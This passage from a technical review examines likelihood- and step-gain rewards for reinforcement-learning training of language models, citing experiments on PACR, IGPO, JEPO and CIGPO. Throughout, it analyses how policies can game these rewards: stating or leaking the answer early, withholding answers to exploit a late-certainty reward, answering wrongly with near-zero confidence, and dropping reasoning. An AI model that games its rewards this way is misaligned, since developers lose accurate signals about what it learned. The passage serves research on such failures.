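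They conclude that rewarding rising confidence steers the policy towards sound reasoning, but that is the converse of what they proved and doesn't follow from it. The identity shows exactly why a step that reveals the answer scores so well. Suppose the reference answer is 204 and its likelihood so far is 0.05. The policy would write a sentence that sets up the right equation with probability 0.30, or 0.36 if it knew the answer. The ratio is 1.2, and the gain, its natural log, is 0.18. The policy would write "The answer is 204" with probability 0.001, or 0.02 if it knew the answer, so the ratio is 20 and the gain is 3.00. That is the most any step could earn here, because it raises the likelihood from 0.05 to 1. A complete and valid derivation could at best earn the same gain.

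During training, the policy samples its steps from the denominator's distribution, because it doesn't know the answer. Averaging over those steps turns the sign around:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, H)}[g(h)] = -D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, H)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, a, H)\big) \le 0$$

If the scorer obeyed Bayes' theorem exactly, the policy's ordinary steps would on average lower the log-likelihood of the reference answer or leave it unchanged. But working through a problem does help real models, because a model forced to answer straight after the question hasn't yet done the calculation. Real models therefore can't obey the theorem exactly. For agents that retrieve documents, *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proves a similar result about the agent's uncertainty and warns that a misleading document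 can still make the gain from a particular search negative.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats a large gain as a sign of cheating. It trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them more easily. A judge model measures the perplexity of the reference answer (the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities) before and after the rewrite. If the perplexity before divided by the perplexity after exceeds a threshold, the rewriter is probably leaking the answer and is penalized. Apart from a small constant, this ratio is the exponential of the per-token gain, and PACR would reward the same large gain as a pivotal step. A large gain can come from either a pivotal step or a leak, depending on what the text says.

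### What PACR's experiments support

Yoon and colleagues trained three models on a standard set of competition problems. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Model | Outcome reward only | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 |

The improvement is consistent, but much of it comes from AIME 2024, a test with only 30 problems. On the other four tests, Dense-PACR's average lead is 0.6 points for the smallest model, 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B.

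The evidence about reasoning quality comes from models that had not yet trained on the reward. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5 sort solutions with correct final answers into coherent ones and spurious ones, which reached the answer through flawed logic or irrelevant steps. Coherent solutions had a higher share of rising steps. This is evidence that steady growth goes with better reasoning, and an early answer followed by padding would tend to score low on the same measure. But the finding supports rewarding the share of rising steps, as Sparse-PACR does, while the better-performing Dense-PACR rewards the size of the gains.

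To test whether the size of a gain reflects a step's importance, they sampled pairs of steps and asked GPT-5 which one mattered more. It chose the step with the larger gain more often than chance. Some of the examples are persuasive. Introducing Vieta's formulas in a problem about a cubic equation gained 4.83 nats, and the first of two divisions in a currency problem gained 5.81. But they told GPT-5 to choose the step that makes the solution's own answer more likely, and to prefer one that moves closer to that answer or "locks in" the result. A bare statement of the answer would win under those instructions, so the comparison can't distinguish a key insight from a step that only gives away the answer.

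### Where an early answer comes from

The training code uses the reference answer for scoring but doesn't show it to the policy, so the policy has to get the answer from somewhere else to state it early.

Multiple-choice questions print the answer among the options, so a model can name one in its first sentence without any reasoning. A wrong guess is penalized much more heavily under a log reward than under plain probability, but every question will have some lucky samples for training to reinforce. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to choose the better of two research ideas, with a reward that covered only the final label and the format. Late in training, the output shrank to nine tokens with no reasoning, and the reward recovered to roughly its earlier level. This shows that a two-option task may need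 very little reasoning, although the reward was not based on answer likelihood.

Search agents can find the answer before they find the facts that connect it to the question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. One search found that Naratheinkha reigned in those years and that Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. A step-gain reward would probably give full credit at this point, because "Pagan dynasty" is now in the context.

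Huang and colleagues tested a closely related case, with rewards that match retrieved text against annotated evidence instead of using likelihoods. Training on final answers alone gave an average F1 score of 51.3. Rewarding each search for the share of needed facts it added raised the score to 54.3, but withholding the reward for a fact until the agent had found its prerequisites lowered it to 53.0. Requiring this order made almost no difference when they added the reward to the whole run's score instead of to individual searches. They also tried rewarding any retrieved document that contained the answer string, even one on an unrelated subject. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, this scored 27.2, compared with 24.9 for final answers alone and 28.8 for the share of needed facts.

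So early credit for outside evidence seems mostly harmless, and sometimes the developer wants an early gain. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for getting replies from users that change the agent's next action, without using a reference answer. The agents learned to clarify what the user wanted early on, before committing to a course of action.

The policy may also recall the answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues found that their original copy of Wikipedia lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The outcome-only agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, and 831 correctly in every run. They suspect that the agent was largely guessing from memory. Training on the same questions several times gives the policy more chances to memorise the answers. A fully memorised answer leaves little step gain, because its probability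 is already high before the first step. The danger is therefore greatest when the policy gives the answer a low probability if it has to answer at once, but can recall it in a sentence or two.

Some answers are easy to guess and check. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that frontier models had reached by guessing, numerical search or working backwards from a candidate, instead of by the derivation the problem called for. These made up 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Short answers that are easy to check were the most vulnerable. For example, one model had to find six consecutive primes from their product, so it took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates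 until one set matched.

Ren and colleagues include much more than early statements of the answer in their count, and they didn't study the effect of a likelihood reward. Still, their figures suggest that on hard problems a policy will often have a plausible answer long before it has a derivation. In that situation, a discounted gain favours stating the answer immediately.

### Training on chains written with the answer in view

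The most careful evidence on how early answers affect a model comes from distillation, in which a student model trains on written solutions. When a model can't solve a problem, a common trick is to show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the harm this does in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems, both with the answer hidden and with it shown, then kept only the solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each set.

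They also defined the answer-first rate, the share of solutions that state the answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 26.6% with the answer hidden and 47.4% with the answer shown. To test whether the early statements caused the damage, they took the solutions written with the answer shown, split them at that 20% mark, and trained on each part separately.

| Solutions used for training | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
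|---|---|
| Answer hidden, all 935 | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, all 935 | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, stated early (438) | 64.2 |
| The same 438, with the first line that states the answer cut out | 88.8 |
| Answer shown, stated later or never (497) | 86.2 |
| Answer hidden, same problems as the 438 | 94.0 |
| Answer hidden, same problems as the 497 | 94.8 |

The untrained model scored 95.2, so training on solutions written with the answer hidden did not lower the score. The table's rows for subsets of the data each come from a single training run. Two repeats of the split gave gaps of 13 and 18 points between early and late statements of the answer, compared with 22 in the table.

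Cutting the one line that states the answer early, typically 1.4% of the text, recovered most of the loss. But training on solutions to the same 438 problems written with the answer hidden did almost no harm, even though 48.9% of them also state the answer in the first fifth, probably because the problems are easy. An early answer seems to be fine if the model worked it out for itself. The harm comes from stating an answer without deriving it and then writing text to justify it.

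The student trained on answer-shown solutions picked up the habit. On new problems, without being shown the answer, it stated its answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. However, the first student also wrote longer responses, and this gap shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when the cut-off for "early" is a fixed number of characters. The two students did about equally well on multiple-choice tests, so accuracy on such tests may not reveal the habit, even though the options make early guessing easiest.

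There is a formal link between this experiment and likelihood rewards. Suppose the scorer is fixed and obeys Bayes' theorem, and that training maximises the total gain minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. For a single question, the best possible policy writes reasoning $z$ with probability

$$\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_0(z \mid q)\left(\frac{\pi_0(z \mid q, a)}{\pi_0(z \mid q)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

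At $\beta = 1$ this is exactly $\pi_0(z \mid q, a)$, the distribution of a writer who knows the answer. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy puts more weight on whatever most gives the answer away. PACR sets $\beta$ to zero.

But Lee and colleagues also found that the loss came mainly from asking the model to reason towards the answer, rather than from showing it the answer. When they showed the answer with either of two neutral instructions instead, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 1.3 and 0.7. Asking the model to derive the result first and state it at the end left a loss of 4.3 points. A likelihood reward contains no instruction to rationalise, and on a new question the policy has no answer to rationalise towards, so the 16-point figure should not be applied to PACR or IGPO. A filter for correct final answers would still miss the problem completely, and PACR's outcome reward is such a filter.

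### Early answers in trained policies

There are few direct observations of early answers in policies trained on likelihood rewards. Yoon and colleagues don't report where in a solution the answer first appears, either before or after training. When Wang and colleagues tested whether IGPO's reasoning supported its answers, they removed only the final answers, so an answer stated earlier would have stayed in the text.

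Zhao and colleagues report the closest thing to an observed case. With the untuned Qwen2.5-7B model, the IGPO agent ended up averaging 1.00 searches per question, against 1.99 for the outcome-only agent. Its exact-match accuracy on PopQA, where one fact is usually enough, was 43.3%, against 41.3% for the other agent. On the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, it scored only 6.9%, against 25.2%. The IGPO agent seems to have learned to search once and then answer, whatever the question. Pooled normalisation could produce this behaviour, since it subtracts the mean gain from the reward for every extra turn, but Zhao and colleagues attribute it to a noisy reward, and nobody has tested which explanation is right. With Qwen3-8B, IGPO's searches were longer in one of the two tool-call formats, so the reward does not inevitably lead to early stopping.

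Ordinary outcome rewards can also lead a model to commit to an answer early. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, saw this emerge when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Among correct solutions, 13.3% of those in which the model had settled on its answer early contained a logical flaw, compared with 6.2% of the rest. Early answers from a policy trained on step gains are therefore weak evidence against the step gain, unless a policy trained from the same starting model on outcome rewards alone gives them less often.

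Gai and colleagues then tried a reward that favours late certainty. They stopped each response at six evenly spaced points, from start to end, and had the policy answer ten times at each. They weighted the share of correct answers by −0.5 at the first point, then −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.5. On a hard version of Countdown, accuracy rose from 19.1% with the outcome reward alone to 61.1%, and the share of correct solutions that contained a flaw fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. Some of the improvement comes from partial credit for wrong responses that had the right answer at some point. But when they applied the new reward only to correct responses, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points.

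This is the best evidence so far that the timing of the answer matters during training, and it is evidence against any discount that favours early disclosure. However, the comparison is with an outcome-only reward, not with a step gain. A policy can also game the new reward by withholding its answer. If the share of correct answers goes 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, the reward is 0.63. If the policy instead withholds its answer until just after halfway and then states it, with shares of 0.05 at the first three points and 0.9 at the last three, the reward is 0.77.

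## Changed calibration and answers learned without reasoning

Training can change how confident the scorer is, and nobody would notice this from reading the reasoning, as they could with an answer stated early. Training can also teach the policy to produce the reference answer with almost no reasoning. Both effects depend heavily on whether the reward is a probability or a log-probability.

### Why a log reward favours calibrated probabilities

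Suppose a question has two options, A and B. Among all the questions that the policy can't tell apart from this one, the reference answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A calibrated policy, whose probabilities match how often it is right, gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Another policy commits to the likelier option and gives it 0.99. These are their average rewards:

| Reward | Calibrated (0.6 and 0.4) | Committed (0.99 and 0.01) |
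|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | −0.67 | −1.85 |

If the policy gives A probability $c$, the average probability reward is $0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$, which rises until $c$ reaches 1. The average log reward is $0.6\log c + 0.4\log(1-c)$. Its slope, $0.6/c - 0.4/(1-c)$, is zero at $c = 0.6$, and any other probability gives a lower average log reward.

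A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The log reward is strictly proper, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives it as perhaps the most familiar example. The plain probability reward is not proper.

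An automatic checker creates the same pressure, because its reward of 1 or 0 has the same expected value as VeriFree's probability reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) says more generally that models trained with checker rewards are likely to be overconfident, because these rewards train for accuracy.

Rewards for a confidence that the model states in words work differently. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) classify a correctness-only reward as weakly proper for stated confidence, since it ignores the confidence and an honest figure does as well as any other. They also show that a model can exploit a log reward on stated confidence by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence near zero. This earns almost 0, the maximum, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success earns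 −0.67 on average. Answer-likelihood rewards don't have this loophole, because they always score the reference answer.

The log reward keeps the policy at 60% in the example only because the policy can't tell the questions apart. Each training question has one fixed answer, so once the policy has seen a question often enough to recognise it, the log reward keeps increasing as the probability of that answer rises to 1. A strictly proper reward therefore gives no protection against memorised answers.

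A change in calibration changes the reward for each step. Suppose the first step raises the answer likelihood from 0.1 to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.9. The gains in log-likelihood are 1.61 and 0.59. If training then doubles the scorer's log-odds on two-option questions, the same three probabilities become 0.012, 0.5 and 0.988, and the gains become 3.71 and 0.68. The first step's share of the total rises from 73% to 85%, although the text is the same.

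### Group normalisation can undo the benefit

A log reward keeps a policy calibrated only if the training method preserves the sizes of the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded each prediction with the log-probability it gave to the actual outcome. The paper compared GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, with a version that only subtracts the mean, and with RLOO and PPO.

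In one experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other three methods. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO's predictions went to the lowest available value whenever the true probability was below 0.5 and to the highest whenever it was above. Accuracy was about the same for all four methods, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration.

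A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains the predictions 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These are the average rewards after normalisation:

| Prediction | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.44 |

When the event happens, the four log scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. When it doesn't, the standard deviation is 0.52, and the prediction of 0.9 is penalized heavily. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on the same scale, which multiplies the small gains by more than six but the heavy penalty by less than two. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias grows as the policy becomes more confident, which makes it self-reinforcing.

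The same arithmetic should apply to answer-likelihood rewards, with two chains of reasoning in place of the two predictions. If the chains lead the scorer to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, division would favour the more confident chain even where 0.7 is the right level. IGPO combines log scores with this division, so it probably loses some of the calibration that a log reward would otherwise give, but the size of the effect is hard to predict because IGPO pools gains from different turns.

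### Accuracy and perplexity on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these rewards. They trained two instruction-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) contain mathematics problems with short answers. Alpaca, which contains general instructions and responses, and NuminaProof, which contains theorems with written proofs, have long answers and about 50,000 training examples each.

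For every reward except JEPO's, they subtracted the mean reward of the other responses in the group and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion above doesn't affect these results. The current policy did the scoring, and the gradient included the answer term. They also trained each model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, without any reasoning.

These results are for Llama on held-out MATH problems, with the reinforcement learning methods averaged over two runs. Greedy accuracy comes from always taking the most likely token, and sampled accuracy from drawing tokens from the policy's distribution. Lower perplexity is better because it means the reference answer is more probable.

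| Training reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.29 |
| Exact match with the reference answer | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 |
| Probability (as in VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 |
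| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 |

Greedy accuracy is almost the same for every reward. All the likelihood rewards beat exact match in three of the four combinations of model and mathematics dataset. With Qwen on DeepScaleR, the two log rewards score 37.9% and 38.1%, slightly below exact match at 38.3%, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the likelihood rewards beat exact match. Most of the differences are too small to matter with two runs each.

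The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy is much larger, as expected from the two-option example. Greedy decoding picks A under both policies and is right 60% of the time. When the answer is sampled, the committed policy is still right about 60% of the time, but the calibrated one is right only 52% of the time because it often picks B. The log-trained Llama model loses 8.6 points on MATH when it samples, while the model trained on exact match loses 1.4. On DeepScaleR, the log-trained model falls from 32.4% to 18.0%.

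Exact-match training of Qwen on DeepScaleR raised greedy accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3%, but it also raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9, meaning that the model typically gave the reference answers a lower probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that raising a right answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 adds almost nothing to a probability reward but a great deal to a log reward. Zhou and colleagues' finding that answer likelihood rises with accuracy therefore doesn't hold for log scores under every reward.

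Some of the overconfidence comes from individual chains of reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also averaged the probability of the reference answer over 32 chains before taking the log. On MATH, this raised the log-probability per token from −1.97 to −1.32 for the probability-trained Llama model, and from −0.79 to −0.68 for the log-trained model. Different chains probably led the probability-trained model to different answers, each with high confidence.

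Perplexity is only indirect evidence of calibration, since it also improves when a policy learns more or picks up the dataset's way of writing answers. But perplexity and the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy together fit the theory well. Scoring steps with a log-trained policy is likely to give more moderate probabilities than scoring them with a policy trained on exact match.

### Reasoning collapse on long answers

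On the datasets with long answers, the log-trained policies almost stopped reasoning. These are the average lengths of the reasoning and the perplexities, before and after training with the log-probability reward:

| Model and dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
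| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The token counts include formatting, and a model that does no reasoning has a count of 5, so 9 tokens are little more than an empty pair of tags. In every row, the final perplexity matches that of the model that never reasoned.

The little text that remained also had no measurable effect. For Llama on proofs, the log-probability per token was −1.1124 with one chain and, to four decimal places, the same when averaged over 32. *BOW* describes this state, in which only the answer term still improves the score.

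With RLPR's reward, the mean token probability, reasoning collapsed in the same way, to 9 tokens for Llama on proofs and 10 for Qwen. With the plain probability reward, Llama still wrote 470 tokens of reasoning before each proof, but its perplexity didn't improve, because the probability of a whole proof is too small to be a useful reward. So on proofs, every reward that improved the policy also removed most of its reasoning.

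On mathematics problems with short answers, by contrast, reasoning got shorter early in training with the log rewards and then recovered. Llama's reasoning on MATH started at 327 tokens and ended at 299. The reasoning was useful on these problems, since fine-tuning without it gave a greedy accuracy of only 14.4% and a worse perplexity than the log reward.

### Why the reasoning disappeared

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the collapse starts because reasoning initially lowers the score. In the untrained model, a reference proof is more likely straight after the question than after a chain of reasoning the model has written.

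They then sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and measured how length correlates with the log answer likelihood. The correlation was slightly positive but close to zero across all the proof problems together, and clearly negative on average within single problems. Training compares only responses to the same question, so the correlation within problems drives it and favours short reasoning from the first update. With the plain probability reward on MATH, the average correlation within problems was slightly positive, and the reasoning didn't get shorter.

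A step-gain reward would create the same pressure. If a chain lowers the log answer likelihood by 0.5 overall, its gains add up to −0.5, while a policy that writes no chain gets 0. These runs also trained directly on the answer, which IGPO's stop-gradient would prevent. IGPO and PACR also reward a correct final answer, which favors keeping the reasoning wherever the policy needs it to answer correctly.

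The early correlation doesn't explain why reasoning never recovers on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider two reasons:

- Long chains may take longer to train, because it is harder to work out which of several hundred tokens helped. This would fit the dip and recovery on mathematics problems, but it doesn't explain why the probability reward causes no dip there. It also suggests that forcing the policy to keep reasoning should eventually pay off, and in their experiments it didn't.
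- A long answer may give the model room to reason internally while writing it, so that separate reasoning adds little. A short answer has too few tokens for that. They suggest testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long, but they haven't done so.

The reward may also be a poor detector of useful reasoning on proofs, because most tokens in a proof are ordinary wording. Suppose, as an invented example, that five tokens in a 300-token proof carry the key idea. A chain of reasoning that finds the idea might raise the probability of each of those five tokens from 0.2 to 0.8, a total gain of 6.9 nats. If the chain also shifts the style slightly, so that each of the other 295 tokens becomes 3% less likely, the loss is 9.0 nats. Training would then discourage the chain even though it found the key idea. A chain that leads to a different valid proof would score even lower.

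### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways to stop the collapse.

They strengthened the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to the starting model. They also tried penalizing the policy for each token its reasoning fell short of a threshold, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens. They set this per-token penalty to roughly cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its reasoning in the first 40 steps. Both methods kept the reasoning longer, but the likelihood of the reference answer got worse as the KL penalty or the threshold increased.

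The warm start is more informative. They had the starting model write reasoning for the training questions, then fine-tuned it to predict the reference answers after that reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. This got the model used to answering after a chain of thought. When they then trained this model with likelihood rewards, its reasoning still shrank, but it settled at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5. Its perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning and was no lower for the same compute.

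So the original collapse happened partly because the model was not used to having reasoning before the answer. Once it was, it kept more of its reasoning, but the reasoning still brought no measurable benefit. However, the starting model's reasoning was often of little use for predicting the proof, so the warm start may also have taught the model to ignore whatever came before the answer.

These experiments show that the answer likelihood can rise while the reasoning disappears, but not that the policy was exploiting the reward. The reward measured how likely the reference proof was, the starting model's reasoning lowered that likelihood, and the policy dropped the reasoning. That is a sensible response if the reasoning was useless. Calling it reward hacking would require evidence that a policy that kept reasoning could have written better proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only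 likelihood on these datasets, so the question remains open.

The collapse is a failure either way for a developer who wants a model that reasons in writing, but it is easy to detect because the reasoning gets shorter early in training. A policy that keeps writing several hundred tokens after its answer has stopped depending on them would be much harder to notice.

### JEPO and longer training

Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs with JEPO. Its main version scores a group of $n$ chains together, using the log of their average answer likelihood:

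$$\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a \mid q, z_i)\right)$$

This penalizes a low-probability chain less than averaging the logs would. Suppose two chains give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The average of their logs is −3.51, while the log of their average is −0.80. If the second chain's probability rises to 0.1, the average log rises by 2.30, but the log of the average rises by only 0.10. JEPO therefore penalizes a confidently wrong chain only lightly when another chain in the group is right.

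Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results fit this. With groups of four, JEPO had higher sampled accuracy but worse perplexity than the plain log reward on both mathematics datasets with both models. For Llama on MATH, JEPO had a sampled accuracy of 35.9% and a perplexity of 3.41, compared with 31.8% and 2.30 for the plain log reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference in greedy accuracy and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worth it in their setting.

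Tang and colleagues trained larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. On MATH test questions, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The 70B model trained with JEPO reached about 70%, modestly ahead of the checker-trained one. The team suspects that a heavily weighted answer term does badly on short answers because it teaches the policy to memorise the reference answer regardless of the reasoning before it.

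They also trained the larger model on about 22,000 mathematics questions, at least 40% of which had answers that the checker couldn't verify but JEPO could still learn from. JEPO improved faster than checker-based training and finished slightly ahead when a language model judged the answers that the checker had rejected. Checker-based training was slightly faster when only the checker's verdict counted. A method that used the checker's reward when at least one response in the group passed, and JEPO otherwise, got most of the benefit of both.

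On a set of about 58,000 proofs, JEPO gave the reference proofs in the test set a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did, at both model sizes. Kwiatkowski and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result. Tang and colleagues say the reasoning before a proof is usually a high-level outline, so the reasoning apparently didn't disappear. When they removed the answer term, the likelihood levelled off at a lower value, which suggests that much of the improvement came from supervised learning.

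Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Tang and colleagues training for about ten times as long, with a learning rate 25 times lower and 64 or 128 questions per update instead of 8. But Tang and colleagues also used larger models, a small KL penalty and a penalty for badly formatted responses. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them kept the reasoning useful.

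Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data. JEPO used far more computing power because it generates four chains for every proof in each pass. Their result is evidence that reasoning can make a reference proof more likely, at least in larger models with a lot of training. It weakens the view that written reasoning is useless for proofs, and makes it more plausible that the collapse in the smaller models happened because they didn't get through an early phase in which reasoning hurts. Neither team tested whether the proofs themselves were better.

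### When long reasoning weakens the signal

Reasoning that gets too long can also make answer-likelihood scores less informative. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, compared the answer likelihoods of responses that ended in right and wrong answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. As the responses got longer, the two kinds received increasingly similar scores, and the spread of scores within each group shrank. Group normalisation would then magnify small differences that have little to do with quality.

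Their measurements are more convincing than their explanation. Kao and colleagues suggest that a long chain may commit the model to an answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. But a chain that committed it to a wrong answer should push the reference answer's probability towards zero, which would make wrong responses easier to tell from right ones. Their proof that scores converge with length assumes that the differences specific to each chain disappear, which is most of what needs proving. Hard questions also tend to produce long responses, so difficulty could account for part of the pattern.

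The remedy is a length penalty that applies only where the reward no longer distinguishes between responses. A group gets the penalty if its shortest response is longer than about 80% of the responses in the batch and the gap between its highest and lowest answer likelihoods is among the smallest fifth. The method also filters out many questions on which the policy is very uncertain when it answers immediately.

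With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the combination raised average accuracy on seven tests from RLPR's 56.2% to 58.0%. After 320 training steps, it had generated 62% fewer tokens than RLPR. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. Kao and colleagues think this may be because the method discourages the long reasoning that such questions need. The length penalty alone gained only 0.6 to 1.9 points on the three mathematics tests.

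The timing of the penalty mattered more. Kao and colleagues normally left it off for the first 160 steps. When they applied it from the start, accuracy fell by 4.9 points on MMLU-Pro, 8.6 on TheoremQA and 7.9 on a set of general questions from the web, which put the policy below plain RLPR on all three.

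## Scoring with a frozen copy

A developer can rule out scorer drift by saving a copy of the policy before training and using that copy for every score. The same text then gets the same score throughout training. If the average reward on a fixed set of questions rises, the rise must come from a change in what the policy writes.

### What freezing removes and what it leaves

Write $\pi_0$ for the frozen copy. With the log of the answer likelihood as the reward, the objective and its gradient become

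$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\,\log \pi_0(a \mid q, z), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_0(a \mid q, z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid q)\big]$$

With a frozen copy as the scorer, the trainable weights appear in only one factor, so the gradient has only the reasoning term, as with a stop-gradient. Unlike a stop-gradient, freezing also removes the drift that comes from shared weights.

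Scoring with a frozen copy adds little overhead if the training code already keeps a copy of the starting model for a KL penalty, since that copy can also do the scoring. The score for the question alone never changes, so the developer can compute it once before training starts.

Freezing the scorer does not stop the policy from gaining reward by stating the answer early. A frozen copy also gives "204" a high probability after "The answer is 204", and it can even increase the reward for such a statement. In the earlier example, memorising an answer cut the largest possible total gain from 3.22 nats to 0.69 when the policy scored itself. The frozen copy has not memorised the answer, so the policy can still gain up to 3.22 nats each time it writes the answer down. The answer then at least appears in the text, where a developer can find it, whereas a current-policy scorer can give a high final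 score to reasoning that never mentions the answer.

### CIGPO on HotpotQA

The agent in *CIGPO* answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one document. It chooses numbered blocks of evidence from a fixed collection and reads them, with a limit of three turns. Each reading turn earns

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

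where $e_i$ is the evidence from turn $i$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability. The last turn earns the F1 score of the answer, or −2 if the output breaks the required format. The weight on the reading rewards rises from 0.1 to 0.3 over 200 training steps.

The formula leaves the agent's own thoughts out of the scorer's input. If the code does too, the agent can't gain reward by writing the answer in a thought, only by choosing a document that makes the answer likely. This protection comes from the scorer's input, so a current-policy scorer with the same input would also have it.

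The paper gives three reasons for using the frozen copy: the reward doesn't drift as the policy changes, GRPO already keeps this copy for its KL penalty, and the scores are stable and reproducible. The second reason is a convenience, and the third follows from the first. None of the reasons concerns text that exploits the scorer.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 test questions:

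| Checkpoint | F1 | Exact match | Format violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.252 | 0.011 | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward only, step 50 | 0.430 | 0.000 | 21.1 |
| Outcome reward only, step 200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100.0 |
| With step gains, step 50 | 0.429 | 0.000 | 31.5 |
| With step gains, step 100 | 0.432 | 0.242 | 4.4 |
| With step gains, step 200 | 0.518 | 0.150 | 12.3 |

The headline comparison is 0.518 with step gains against 0.430 for the best checkpoint trained with outcome rewards alone. But the two methods were level at step 50, and step gains took the lead only after the outcome-only agent had started to produce garbled text. With step gains, exact match also fell from 0.242 to 0.150 in the second half of training.

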